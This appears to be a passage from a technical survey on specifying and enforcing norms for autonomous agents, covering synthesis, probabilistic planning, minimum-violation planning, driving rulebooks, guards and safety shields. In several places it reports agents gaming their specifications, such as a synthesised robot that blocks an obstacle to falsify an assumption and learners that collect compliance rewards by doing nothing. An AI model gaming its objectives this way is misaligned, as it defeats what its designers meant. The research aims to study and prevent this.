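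The assumption about deliveries can fail in the same way. If an author writes "no data arrive before an order" as G(hold → authorised), the agent can break the assumption by collecting data without an order, and the specification then places no further limits on it. The author should refer to deliveries, which the agent doesn't control, instead of to holding.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) shows that existing tools regularly produce strategies that succeed by making the assumption about the environment false. In one example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with three columns and two rows. The robot has to visit two corners infinitely often, on the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. The synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the robot moves onto one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever.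 The obstacle can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the robot satisfies its specification without visiting its own corners again.

Their remedy adds a requirement, called non-conflictingness, that at every point some continuation exists in which the environment fulfils its "infinitely often" assumptions. No LTL formula can express this, because it concerns what remains possible rather than what happens on a single trace. In CTL*, it has the same form, A G E F, as the earlier norm that a customer must always be able to withdraw consent. The requirement would also rule out a records agent that never requests an order, because the court could then never grant one.

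The new algorithm has the same worst-case growth as the usual one when both work on whole sets of states at once, but it was slower on most of the mazes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 second | 46 states, under 1 second |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 seconds | 5,799 states, 201 seconds |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 second | 14,259 states, 32 seconds |

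All the strategies in this table from the usual algorithm block the obstacle, which helps to explain why those strategies are so small. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, blocking became impossible. The usual algorithm then needed 3,926 states for the 3 × 20 maze, compared with 6,000 for the new one.

Non-conflictingness assumes that the environment can take whatever route the agent leaves open. If the obstacle has to return to its first corner to recharge before crossing the maze, a non-conflicting robot might still block it. Majumdar and colleagues do not resolve what to do when no non-conflicting strategy exists.

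### When the probabilities are known

Treating the court as an opponent ignores any evidence about how often it grants requests. A modeller who has such evidence can use a Markov decision process (MDP) instead, and the planner can then maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

The planner first forms the product of the MDP and the formula's automaton. A product state (s, q) pairs a state s of the MDP with a state q of the automaton. When the agent takes action a, the MDP moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the automaton reads the labels of that step and moves to q′. The product is itself an MDP, and its states contain everything about the past that matters for the formula. The best achievable probability V satisfies

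V(s, q) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, q′)

with V = 1 where the agent can stop in an accepting state and V = 0 where it can no longer satisfy the formula. The planner sets V to 0 everywhere else and applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. A policy that achieves the maximum then follows from the values. The time needed is polynomial in the size of the product. For infinite traces, the planner first finds the parts of the product in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying the acceptance condition, and then maximises the probability of reaching one.

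Suppose a delivery follows any action with probability 0.1, as in the earlier calculation, and the court grants each request with probability p. The agent can also close its inbox, which prevents all deliveries after that step. The formula is Norm 1 with the reporting goal. An agent that closes the inbox first succeeds with probability 0.9, because a delivery can occur only at that first step. An agent that leaves it open and keeps requesting succeeds with probability x, where x = p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × x.

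| Chance that the court grants a request | Keep requesting | Close the inbox first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Which policy is better depends on whether p is above or below about 0.47, so an error in the estimate of p can lead the planner to choose the worse policy as well as report the wrong probability.

For the repaired Norm 2 with the reporting goal, the maximum probability is 1 for any p above zero, even though the same formula was unrealisable against a court that may refuse forever. Endless refusal is still a possible run, but its probability is zero. The MDP replaces the assumption about the court with the assumption that each request has the same independent chance of success. If the court instead has a fixed policy of refusing this office, requesting again won't help.

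### Leaving the agent a choice

A synthesised strategy normally fixes one action for each situation, even where several would comply. An office may prefer to let the agent choose, for instance so it can do other work on the way to its report. For a safety property, the agent may simply take any action that keeps it among the winning states, and this single rule allows every winning strategy. Shields block the actions that this rule excludes.

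With a goal such as F report, an agent can stay among the winning states forever without reporting. Zhu and De Giacomo, in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*, prove that no single list of permitted actions for each situation can cover all winning strategies for such a goal. A list that allows every finite delay also allows the agent to delay forever.

Their solution uses two lists. The *deferring* list contains every action that keeps the agent among the winning states, and the *non-deferring* list contains only actions that bring it closer to the goal. The agent may choose freely from the deferring list but must eventually switch permanently to the non-deferring list. With an order in force, the records agent could collect, delete and collect again any number of times before switching to reading and reporting. Together, the two lists cover exactly the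 set of winning strategies. On 391 realisable test problems, computing both lists took only slightly longer than computing a single strategy.

Strategy templates describe sets of winning strategies on infinite traces by putting conditions on moves. A template can forbid some moves, allow others only finitely often, and require the agent to take certain moves infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to. For the records agent, a template could forbid reading without an order and allow only finitely many deletions once an order is in force. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) extends templates to games with quantities, such as an energy supply that must not run out.

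Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, use sets of permitted strategies to supervise agents whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as agents based on machine learning. A manager gives each agent a goal and assumptions about the others. Enforceᵥ(φ, Θ) is the set of all strategies with which agent v guarantees φ, provided the other agents choose their strategies from the sets in Θ. Assumptions can be nested, so agent 1 can assume that agent 2 pursues a goal under its own assumptions about agent 1.

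From such an expression, an algorithm builds a *guardrail automaton*, which reads the history so far and raises an alarm once no permitted strategy could have produced it. In the pub example, this happens when the researcher drives to the pub, before any rule has been broken, because the researcher can no longer get home as required. The last move before the alarm shows who is responsible, since until then the history was consistent with a permitted strategy. The guardrail cannot detect a violation that no finite history reveals. For example, with F report, it would never raise an alarm against an agent that keeps putting off its report.

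With these expressions, a manager can also check whether every combination of permitted strategies satisfies a requirement on the whole system. This check, synthesis, and deciding whether a history should raise an alarm all take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The manager also needs to check that the assumptions can be satisfied. For example, no strategy of the senders can guarantee G(hold → authorised), because the agent can always collect data itself. If the manager assumes that the senders guarantee it, the set of assumed strategies is empty, and every strategy of the agent counts as permitted.

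### Generating norms for a whole group

Synthesis can also produce the norms themselves. Shoham and Tennenholtz designed their traffic laws for robots by hand. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues compute a norm that achieves a given system objective from a description of what each agent can do. Their method needs no information about the agents' goals, so it suits systems whose agents come from different organisations.

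In this setting, a norm is a finite state machine that tracks events and lists which actions are currently illegal for which agents. Because its state depends on past events, it can forbid running an experiment before ethical approval or greeting someone the agent has already met that day. The method assumes that the system prevents illegal actions. The algorithm treats the norm as an additional player's strategy and searches for a strategy that makes the objective true.

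Objectives are formulas of ATL*, an extension of alternating-time temporal logic, so they can express what a group should or should not be able to bring about. One example requires that a set D of juvenile delinquents cannot organise a road race, written ¬⟨⟨D⟩⟩ F road_race. A ban on fast driving would achieve this but also slow down ambulances. If the objective also requires that ambulances be able to drive fast, the ban has to exempt them, for example by applying only to D. A new norm can undermine objectives that older norms secured, so the designer must include those objectives in the formula too.

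The problem's complexity depends on how often the formula alternates between "has a strategy" and "whatever the others do". With k alternations, the problem is in (k+1)-EXPTIME. Typically k is 1 or 2, so the worst-case running time is doubly or triply exponential. Finding which existing norms to remove to make a new objective achievable is 2EXPTIME-complete.

Norm synthesis offers the records agent another way to deal with unrequested deliveries. The office could ask for a norm under which the agent can satisfy Norm 1 and also report once the court grants an order. One solution prohibits senders from delivering personal data before an order is in force. The environment assumption then becomes a rule for the senders, and the agent's proof depends on a system that stops early deliveries.

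## Choosing which norms to break when not all can be kept

A planner that maximises the probability of obeying every norm cannot rank policies when that probability is zero for all of them. Suppose a robot has to keep every room clean at all times (G roomsClean) while a person keeps making messes. Every policy eventually breaks this norm, so a robot that cleans all day and one that never leaves its charger both score zero. Joining other norms to this one with "and" still leaves every policy at zero, so the robot could injure someone without lowering its score.

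The records agent faces the same tie once unrequested data have broken Norm 1. To choose sensibly, an agent needs a way to compare plans that each break at least one norm.

### Suspending a norm at a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let an agent suspend a norm for a price. Their method works on a Markov decision process (MDP):

1. Write each norm as an LTL formula with a weight w, and build its automaton.
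2. At every step, let the agent choose an ordinary action and also decide, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. The automaton of a kept norm reads the step as usual. The automaton of a suspended norm skips the step and stays in its current state, and the agent pays w.
3. Multiply each payment at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor just below 1, and add up the results:

   cost = Σₜ γᵗ · (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

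4. Combine the MDP with all the automata, as in ordinary planning with probabilities, and look for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that every automaton accepts.

The discount keeps the total penalty for suspending a norm forever finite, at w/(1 − γ). While carrying out the policy, the agent also reconsiders after each step which past steps it should treat as suspended, given what has happened since.

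Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner that shares two rooms with a person. The norms are to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not talk to someone who is speaking (weight 5), avoid damage to the robot (weight 200), and prevent injury to people (weight 40,000). The discount factor is 0.99. When cleaning is the only norm, the robot occasionally suspends it to recharge, because a flat battery would mean suspending it forever. In the other three cases, norms conflict.

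| Situation | Option | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot | wait three steps for it to dry | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² | 2.9701 |
| | vacuum it | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Broken glass that could injure the person | ignore it for one step | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 | 5,001 |
| | vacuum it | 200 × 1 | 200 |
| Broken glass while the person is on the phone | warn the person and leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) | 103.96 |
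| | vacuum it | 200 × 1 | 200 |

In the first case, the robot waits for the puddle to dry and cleans the other room in the meantime if necessary. In the second case, the person walks into the room with probability 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass carries a penalty of at least 5,001, and the robot vacuums it despite the damage. In the third case, the robot needs one step to reach the person, and the probability that the person is still talking by then is 0.8. The robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor permanently.

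### How easily the choice changes

The first two choices would change only if the norms' weights changed greatly. The robot would vacuum the puddle only if the cleaning norm's weight were about 67 times as large, and it would ignore the glass for a step only if the injury norm's weight fell by about 96 percent. The third choice depends on much smaller differences.

| Cleaning weight | Discount factor | Warn and leave the glass | Vacuum | Cheaper option |
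|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 103.96 | 200 | warn |
| 2 | 0.99 | 203.96 | 200 | vacuum |
| 1 | 0.995 | 203.98 | 200 | vacuum |

Of the 103.96, only 3.96 comes from the interruption. The other 100 is the penalty for leaving the glass there forever, which doubles if the cleaning weight doubles or if 1 − γ halves. The choice changes at a cleaning weight of about 1.96 or a discount factor of about 0.9949, and few people could say with confidence whether their own values for these parameters would be above or below those thresholds.

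Even the length of a time step can matter. If a modeller halves it and adjusts the discount factor to match, but leaves the cleaning weight at 1 per step, warning again incurs a penalty of more than 200.

Kasenberg and Scheutz say that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable, and they consider averaging wrongness per step instead. The robot would then vacuum the glass, because the damage happens only once, while the floor would stay dirty. But an average over an endless run also ignores every other violation that ends, however serious. A fixed time limit would bring back a cut-off, here at about 196 steps.

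Adding up expected costs also determines how the robot trades one risk against another. If an injury is assigned a cost of 40,000 and damage to the robot a cost of 200, a 0.5 percent chance of the injury has the same expected cost as certain damage. The robot would therefore accept any smaller chance of injuring someone to avoid that damage. A designer may find this reasonable when the injury is a scratch and the robot is worth millions, or unacceptable at any price, but the weights determine the robot's choice either way.

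Computation is another obstacle, because the numbers of states and actions in the combined model grow exponentially with the number of norms. Each ordinary action has one version for every combination of kept and suspended norms, which makes 16 versions with four norms and about a million with twenty.

### Minimum-violation planning

Robotics researchers had already studied a simpler version of the problem, in which every action has one outcome. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give each formula φᵢ a reward, which a run τ earns if it satisfies the whole formula. The planner maximises

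Rew(τ) = the sum of rew(φᵢ) over all formulas φᵢ that τ satisfies.

Suppose the records agent holds unrequested data, the court will never grant an order, and no audit is planned. Then no plan satisfies all three of the office's requirements for the agent: Norm 2, the retention rule "delete nothing until the audit", and the goal of reporting, which requires reading data first.

| Plan | Norm 2 | Retention rule | Report | Total with rewards 4, 2, 1 | Total with rewards 3, 2, 2 |
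|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the data | kept | broken | no | 4 | 3 |
| Keep the data unread | broken | kept | no | 2 | 2 |
| Read the data and report | broken | kept | yes | 3 | 4 |

The agent deletes the data under the first set of rewards but reads them unlawfully under the second, because two lesser formulas together outweigh Norm 2, even though it still carries the largest reward. Tůmová and colleagues point out that rewards of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ for n formulas, like those in the first set, prevent this. Each reward then exceeds the sum of all the lower ones, so the planner follows a strict order of priority.

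Tůmová and colleagues find an optimal run in a single search, whereas trying every subset of n formulas separately can take 2ⁿ searches. They merge the formulas' automata into one automaton that can leave out any formula, and attach each formula's reward to the transitions that lead into its part of the automaton. A modified graph search then finds the run with the highest reward in the product of this automaton and the model. They prove that the result is optimal. The algorithm's running time is slightly more than linear in the size of the product, but the product can grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas.

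When the reward is for satisfying a whole formula, an agent that has read unlawful data once has lost the reward for Norm 2 and loses nothing more by doing it again. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method avoids this by applying a penalty at each step. Versions of minimum-violation planning that measure how badly a run breaks the rules also avoid it. For example, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) presents a planner for a car that can reach its goal only by temporarily breaking some road rules. The planner first minimises the route's level of unsafety and only then a cost function. The paper reports an implementation on an autonomous vehicle system for urban transport. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) devotes a section to the general problem and describes the aim as "formally justifiable violation" of rules.

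### Strict priority with degrees of violation

Grandi and colleagues rank plans by the first level of values on which they differ. The same rule works for violations that come in degrees. Let cᵢ(x) be the degree to which plan x breaks norm i, with the most important norm first. Plan x is better than plan y if

cᵢ(x) < cᵢ(y) for some i, and cⱼ(x) = cⱼ(y) for every j < i.

Under this rule, called lexicographic order, the robot's choice in the phone example no longer depends on weights or a discount factor. If the norms are ranked injury, damage, interruption, cleaning, the robot warns the person. But because no amount of harm to a lower norm can justify even the smallest violation of a higher one, the robot also leaves broken glass on the floor forever to avoid a single episode of damage, which many owners would not want.

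Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, prefer a strict priority order to weights for automated cars. They argue that the right weights change from one traffic situation to the next, that people misread them, and that a planner using them has to put metres, seconds and speeds on a common scale before adding them. They acknowledge that a strict order lets tiny differences decide between plans. If one plan has violations of 3.005 and 100 on two norms, listed by priority, and another has 3.006 and 2, the planner chooses the first because its violation of the higher-priority norm is 0.001 smaller.

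Their remedy is to sort the violations of each norm into a few levels, so that differences within a level don't count. This also lets them reduce the whole order to one number:

s = Σᵢ ℓᵢ · 2^Bᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the level of violation of norm i, and Bᵢ is the number of bits needed to store the levels of all lower-priority norms. In their example, a car must pass a broken-down vehicle. Collision has two levels, progress has seven and lane keeping has four, so s = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane keeping. Overtaking and returning to the lane scores 5, staying in the lane and making little progress scores 20, and a trajectory that ends in a collision scores 48. This formula extends the powers of two in Tůmová and colleagues' paper to norms with more than two levels.

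Two plans within the same level count as equal on a norm, so a lower-priority norm decides between them, and the planner can choose the plan that the exact order would have ranked second. Finer levels make such errors smaller but bring back the sensitivity to small differences.

Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules, ranging from collision avoidance to keeping to a schedule. It took 0.38 seconds on average to find a plan. The usual method, which optimises one norm at a time and holds the earlier results fixed, took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a plan in 51.3 percent of the scenarios. Some of these failures may come from the implementation, which discarded every sampled trajectory that fell short of the earlier results. The new planner is still too slow for the simulated car, which needs a new plan every 0.2 seconds, and it has not yet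 been tested on real roads.

### Rulebooks that leave some priorities open

A strict order requires its author to rank every pair of rules, even pairs on which nobody has a settled view. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, drop this requirement in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). In a rulebook, each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the author ranks only those rules whose priority is clear. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

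One of their examples has four trajectories for a car that meets an obstacle:

- Trajectory a stays in the lane, and the obstacle blocks it.
- Trajectory b stays in the lane and passes too close to the obstacle.
- Trajectories c and d keep their distance but cross the lane boundary, and d is longer than c.

The rulebook ranks "do not get blocked" highest and "keep the path short" lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, unranked relative to each other. This makes *a* the worst choice and *c* better than *d*, but leaves *b* and *c* incomparable. A manufacturer could settle this by adding one priority. The car takes *b* if lane keeping comes first and *c* if clearance does.

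Censi and colleagues prove that adding priorities in this way never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore fix the most important priorities by law and leave the rest to manufacturers. The same guarantee covers a new rule only if that rule ranks below all the existing ones. A legislature that adds a rule near the top has to recheck how the whole rulebook ranks plans.

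In an experiment with the planner for nuTonomy's research car, changing one priority in the rulebook changed which collision the planner chose. The researchers gave the planner false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. The car could not avoid a collision under the braking limit they had set. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle driving against the traffic, which would be at fault.

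nuTonomy's production system used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen ranked groups.

#### Comparing rulebooks with people's judgments

Researchers can measure whether people agree with a rulebook. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) provides human preferences between possible trajectories in 92 traffic scenarios. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used these data to test a rulebook with 19 rules. Since 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ different orders, they sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups. They left the two lowest groups, progress and passenger comfort, out of the test because the data did not support them.

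| Method | Agreement with people's preferences |
|---|---|
| Rulebook of Chang and colleagues | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree | 78.4% |
| Random forest (a learned model) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression (a learned model) | 79.1% |

The rulebook did about as well as models trained on the data, and a person can see why it ranks one trajectory above another. Perfect agreement is out of reach, since the median annotator agreed with the majority only about 84 percent of the time. When Chang and colleagues chose a separate order of groups for each scenario, agreement rose to about 86 percent. They picked each order to match preferences already recorded for that scenario, so this figure shows how well rulebooks can fit people's existing judgments, not how well they would predict new ones.

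In one scenario, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The rulebook favoured changing lanes to gain distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The clearance rule measures distance regardless of who reduced it. Censi and colleagues had taken responsibility into account for collisions, and the same could be done for clearance by adding more rules.

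The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. One rule requires the car to stay on the correct side of the road. Checking only the car's centre point, instead of its whole outline, changed the rulebook's ranking of 69 pairs of trajectories and lowered agreement by about two percentage points.

Chang and colleagues also searched simulated traffic for situations in which two driving programs would fail. Between 77 and 99 percent of the sampled runs broke at least one rule. A test for full compliance would have rejected all of these runs alike, but a score that weights each broken rule by its rank separated minor failures from serious ones.

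These comparisons assume that the outcome of each trajectory is known. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. Whoever writes the rulebook must then also decide how a small chance of a serious violation compares with a large chance of a minor one. Agents that learn by trial and error can also follow ranked norms, but they need different algorithms.

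### What is still proved

When a plan must break some norms, a proof can at best show that no other plan in the model does better under the stated weights or order. Tůmová and colleagues proved such a theorem. Like the proofs about the aircraft agent's choices, it holds even if the ranking is bad.

Some newer planners don't guarantee even that much. Halder and colleagues' search would reach the best plan only with unlimited samples. On the same 1,750 scenarios, five other search methods each found a strictly better trajectory in between about 7 and 26 percent of cases. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, the lowest-cost behaviour may fail to visit states that a norm's automaton must visit infinitely often. Taking a random action now and then fixes this in general but can raise the cost. In all their tests, an extra computation made the random actions unnecessary.

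The weights and priorities are moral or legal choices. Censi and colleagues conclude that those concerning safety and liability belong in national or global regulation, after public debate, and "should not be up to engineers". A software default can also set these priorities. Kasenberg and colleagues describe a shopping robot that has money for only one of the two items its owner wants. It doesn't bring both because that would mean stealing, which breaks a more important rule. But any norm a user adds automatically outranks all earlier ones, so if the owner repeated the order to bring everything as a new norm, it could outrank the ban on theft. The researchers suggest asking the user where a new norm belongs and making some moral norms impossible to remove.

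Halder and colleagues propose a further check for cars, in which a human operator or an automated verifier must approve any plan that deliberately breaks a rule before the car carries it out. Without approval, the car would switch to a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

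## Blocking and penalising violations as an agent acts and learns

An agent that learns by trial and error has no finished plan to check in advance. At each step, its designer can still block actions that lead to violations, or penalise violations so that the agent learns to avoid them.

### Why blocking works for "never" but not for "eventually"

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study a component they call a guard, which blocks violations. After each step, the guard uses the history to select which possible next states to allow. It enforces a norm if every infinite run it allows complies with the norm and it always allows at least one next state. The enforcement is perfect if the guard also allows every compliant run.

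For every safety norm that a system can keep, some guard prevents all violations without blocking any behaviour the norm allows. This is not true of liveness norms such as F report ("eventually report"). As with Zhu and De Giacomo's lists of permitted actions, a guard that allows every finite delay also allows the agent to delay forever. If the agent is ready to report, a guard that forbids waiting after the tenth step enforces the norm, but this added deadline also rules out a report at step 20, which the norm allows.

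A norm with its own deadline, such as "report before the audit", is a safety property, so this problem does not arise. The guard only has to keep the agent from running out of time to comply.

The guard has to look far enough ahead to do that. In one of the paper's examples, a system can take two routes. One passes through two harmless states and then gets stuck in a state that breaks the norm, while the other is harmless forever. A guard that looks three steps ahead blocks the bad route at the start. One that looks only two steps ahead lets the system take it and, one step later, has no next state to allow.

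To enforce a norm of the form G p, a guard never needs to look more steps ahead than the model has states. It takes less computation to list in advance all the states from which a violation is unavoidable, which an algorithm can do in time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. At run time, the guard then looks one step ahead and checks the list. With enough lookahead, guards can also enforce liveness norms, but only by excluding some compliant runs.

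These guards control the next state of the whole system, including what other agents and the environment do. Such a guard could stop a delivery to the records agent, whereas a component that controls only the agent's own actions cannot, so it has to avoid more states.

### Complying by stopping

A blocked agent may be left with nothing it is allowed to do. The norm-enforcing layer that van Riemsdijk and colleagues described in 2013 makes the agent stop in that case. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015), van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues call this weak compliance and argue that it is too weak. Their example is a care robot. A patient's family wants it to leave the room as soon as they come in, and a physician wants it to hold a device immediately on request. If both happen at once, the robot can stop and count as weakly compliant without leaving the room or holding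 the device.

Strong compliance requires every step of an infinite run to satisfy the norms, and stopping of this kind violates it. The agent may wait at a step as long as no norm requires an action there. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent strongly complies if and only if it never reaches a state of conflict, where every continuation requires an action that the agent cannot perform, an action that another norm forbids, or two actions at once.

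Some sets of norms can never lead to such a conflict:

- Prohibitions on the next action are safe because the agent can always wait.
- Duties to act at the next step are safe if the agent can always perform the action when the duty applies, and if no two duties apply at the same time.
- Norms of the form "once triggered, do a before b" are safe because the agent can put off b forever.

For the records agent, G(collect → authorised) is a prohibition of the first kind. Norm 2 fits the third form if its U is replaced with W. The paper's norms cannot express "eventually" without a deadline.

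### Shields

A shield blocks actions that could lead to a violation later, even if they are harmless now. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to learning agents. Their method builds a shield in four steps:

1. Write the safety norm as an automaton.
2. Write a second automaton that describes how the environment can respond to the agent's actions.
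3. Combine the two into a game between agent and environment, and compute the winning states, from which the agent can avoid a violation forever whatever the environment does.
4. In each state, allow exactly those actions that lead to a winning state whatever happens next.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second whether or not it is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent must learn to save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

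The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to the limit of 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres before the agent may reopen a closed valve. The game has 602 states, and the agent can win from most of them.

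The same reasoning applies to the records agent. Suppose its inbox starts closed and the agent can open it. A shield for Norm 1 blocks *collect* until an order is in force. It also blocks *open*, because a delivery could follow that the agent could not prevent.

The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or afterwards, by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one. The second method also works for an agent that has finished learning. The agent can be a neural network or a language model, since the shield needs only the chosen action from the agent.

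#### What the shield needs to know

The environment model needs no probabilities and can leave out details that have no bearing on the norm, such as the heater's energy use, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that under this condition no run breaks the norm, even while the agent is still learning. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it must. Every blocked action would carry some risk of a violation, whatever the agent did next, in at least one environment that fits the model and everything observed so far.

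The guarantee ends if the environment does something the model excludes. This counts as a win for the agent in the game, because the agent only has to comply in environments that fit the model. So if water flowed into the tank at 3 litres per second even once, the shield would move to a state in which it allows every action from then on, leaving the tank unprotected. A designer can avoid this by having the shield raise an alarm or switch to a cautious fallback when it reaches that state.

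#### Shields that also enforce liveness

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shielding as successful for norms of the safety type. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends it to liveness. Its shield, built from strategy templates, corrects the actions of a policy the agent has already learned, and designers can adjust how much it interferes and add requirements while the agent is running. This doesn't contradict the result about guards, because a shield can enforce "eventually" if it pushes the agent to act before the norm strictly requires it.

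### Shields when the model is uncertain

If a small risk of violation is acceptable, the designer can set a limit on its probability. The shield then needs a Markov decision process (MDP), whose transition probabilities usually have to be estimated. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate an interval for each probability from samples and build the shield for the worst case within those intervals.

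As in the earlier example of the records agent, a delivery follows any action with probability 0.1, and the agent keeps requesting an order until the court grants one. Suppose the office accepts a 5 percent risk of breaking Norm 1, the delivery rate is known, and the court has granted 70 percent of past requests. The intervals below are 95 percent confidence intervals of the kind the paper uses.

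| Past requests | Interval for the court's grant rate | Risk at the estimate of 0.70 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 4.1% | 4.7% |

A shield based on the single estimate would let the agent start in both cases. The robust method can build a shield from 1,000 past requests but not from 100, because with only 100 the true risk could well be above 5 percent.

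While the agent acts, the shield tracks a violation budget, which starts at the permitted risk. Before each action, the agent divides the budget among the possible next states. Each state must receive at least the risk unavoidable from there, and the expected budget after the action must not exceed the current budget, even in the worst case. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield allows every policy that stays within the permitted risk and no others.

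The second half of that result means that a shield can permit deliberate violations of a norm. If the court's grant rate is exactly 0.7, requesting an order carries a risk of 4.1 percent, which leaves 0.9 percentage points of the risk budget unused. The shield therefore allows the agent to choose at random at the start, with a probability of a little less than 1 percent, to collect data unlawfully on purpose. A limit on the probability of violation does not distinguish accidental violations from deliberate ones. An office that cares about the difference needs a second norm, such as G(collect → authorised), with no permitted risk.

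The researchers tested the method on two versions each of three simulated environments. Their robust shields met the required safety level. With few samples, shields built from single estimates earned high rewards but often missed that level, and the robust shields were overcautious or impossible to build. Each satisfaction rate comes from 15 test episodes per policy and three training runs, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the experiment.

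The proof assumes that all the intervals contain the true probabilities. In these tests, the chosen confidence that they all do was 95 percent, which leaves a chance of up to 5 percent that the guarantee does not hold. Samples also cannot show that an outcome is impossible, so the designer has to know which outcomes are possible or assume a minimum probability for each. The method needs a simulator because it samples every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

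*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes its intervals from a fixed set of recorded data and also builds the shield for the worst case. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a shield based on a learned model with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that needs no model.

### From rewarding compliance to punishing violations

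In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. Designers can discourage violations by subtracting points for them, but this requires a way to identify which actions are violations.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to identify forbidden actions. An earlier version of the tool removed these actions from the agent's options. The new one lets the agent act and penalises it when the prover derives that the action was forbidden. The method handles rules with exceptions, such as a ban on proceeding at a red light combined with permission to turn right when it is safe. But running the prover at every training step is slow, and the method does not cover norms about the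 order of events.

Restraining bolts do not use the prover. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced them in 2019 and named them after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A restraining bolt is a list of LTLf formulas, each with a reward. The agent's state includes the current state of each formula's automaton, and the agent receives a formula's reward at every step where that formula is true of the trace so far.

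Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that agents waste time when they are taught a norm in the obvious way, by attaching a reward to its compliance specification. A formula such as G(at_tree → ¬extract), "never take wood from a tree", is true at every step until the agent breaks it. The agent therefore earns the reward even if it does nothing, and earns more the longer the episode lasts.

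They illustrate this with a small version of the merchant game. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it brings to market. It starts in a dangerous area, where it can fight the bandits and move on, or keep making hopeless attempts to escape until the game ends after 15 of them. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of r for compliance, the options are worth:

| Behaviour | Points from the game | Points from the bolt |
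|---|---|---|
| Take only the ore and sell it | 75.4 | 6.51r |
| Take the ore and the wood and sell both | 143.0 | 5.86r |
| Stay with the bandits until the game ends | −10.3 | 7.94r |

The merchant obeys the norm and does its job only if the first row has the highest total. No value of r achieves this, because r would have to be above 103.1 for the first row to beat taking wood and below 60.0 for it to beat staying with the bandits.

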